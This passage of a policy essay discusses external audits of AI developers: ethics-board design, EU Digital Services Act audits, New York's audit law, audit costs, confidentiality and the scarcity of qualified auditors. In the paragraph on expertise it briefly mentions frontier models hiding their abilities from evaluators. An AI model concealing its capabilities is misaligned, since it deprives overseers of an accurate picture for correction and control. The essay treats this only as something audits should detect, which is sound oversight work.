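Schuett, Reuel and Carlier describe several choices in designing an AI ethics board. One is whether the board's decisions bind the company, and in their view no single answer suits every company. A compromise is to require the company to reply in public. It may reject the board's advice, but it has to say so and give a reason.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to be audited every year by an auditor they choose and pay. If the result isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain in writing how it will act on each recommendation or why it won't, and it must later publish the audit and its reply. Many of the first reports, published in late 2024, listed failures. Auditors will evidently criticize a paying client when the law tells them what to check and a regulator can fine the client anyway.

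Requiring a company to answer its reviewers has limits, because the company can make its record sound better than it is, as Meta did in its replies to its consultants. But Meta published its answers item by item, so outsiders could correct its count. New York's law doesn't require any such answers from employers, and adding the requirement would mean perhaps a page of writing for them.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

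Small employers can reasonably object to the cost of an audit. New York reduced that burden by letting companies pool their data, which is partly why the audits reveal so little about any one company. A better compromise would be to let small employers share an audit and require large ones to use their own data.

The objection about cost is weak for frontier companies. An audit team of 20 people at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and much less for the largest developers. These figures are illustrative, but even an audit several times as expensive would be affordable. Delay could cost more than the fees if a release had to wait for the auditor, but a yearly audit of the company's practices doesn't require that.

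Companies have better reason to worry about secrecy. An auditor with full access could leak a model's design to a competitor, or details of its dangerous abilities to a criminal. This is a good reason to vet auditors and make them work on the company's own computers. It is also a reason to omit some findings from the public version, but not to withhold them from the auditor. Illinois makes roughly this distinction by giving the auditor the unredacted documents.

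The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem. Gerchick and colleagues found that only 11 firms did all the New York audits, which mostly involved dividing one percentage by another. Far fewer people can judge whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities, and many of them have worked for AI companies or would like to. Strict conflict-of-interest rules will shrink the supply further. METR refuses company money, so a developer can't simply hire it as an auditor.

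Illinois's requirement starts in 2028, which gives the field about a year and a half to train auditors, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Under the White House schedule, six companies have four weeks to find auditors from the same small group. Some companies will probably turn to large accounting or consulting firms, which know how to check whether a company follows its written procedures but have less experience judging whether those procedures would contain a dangerous model.
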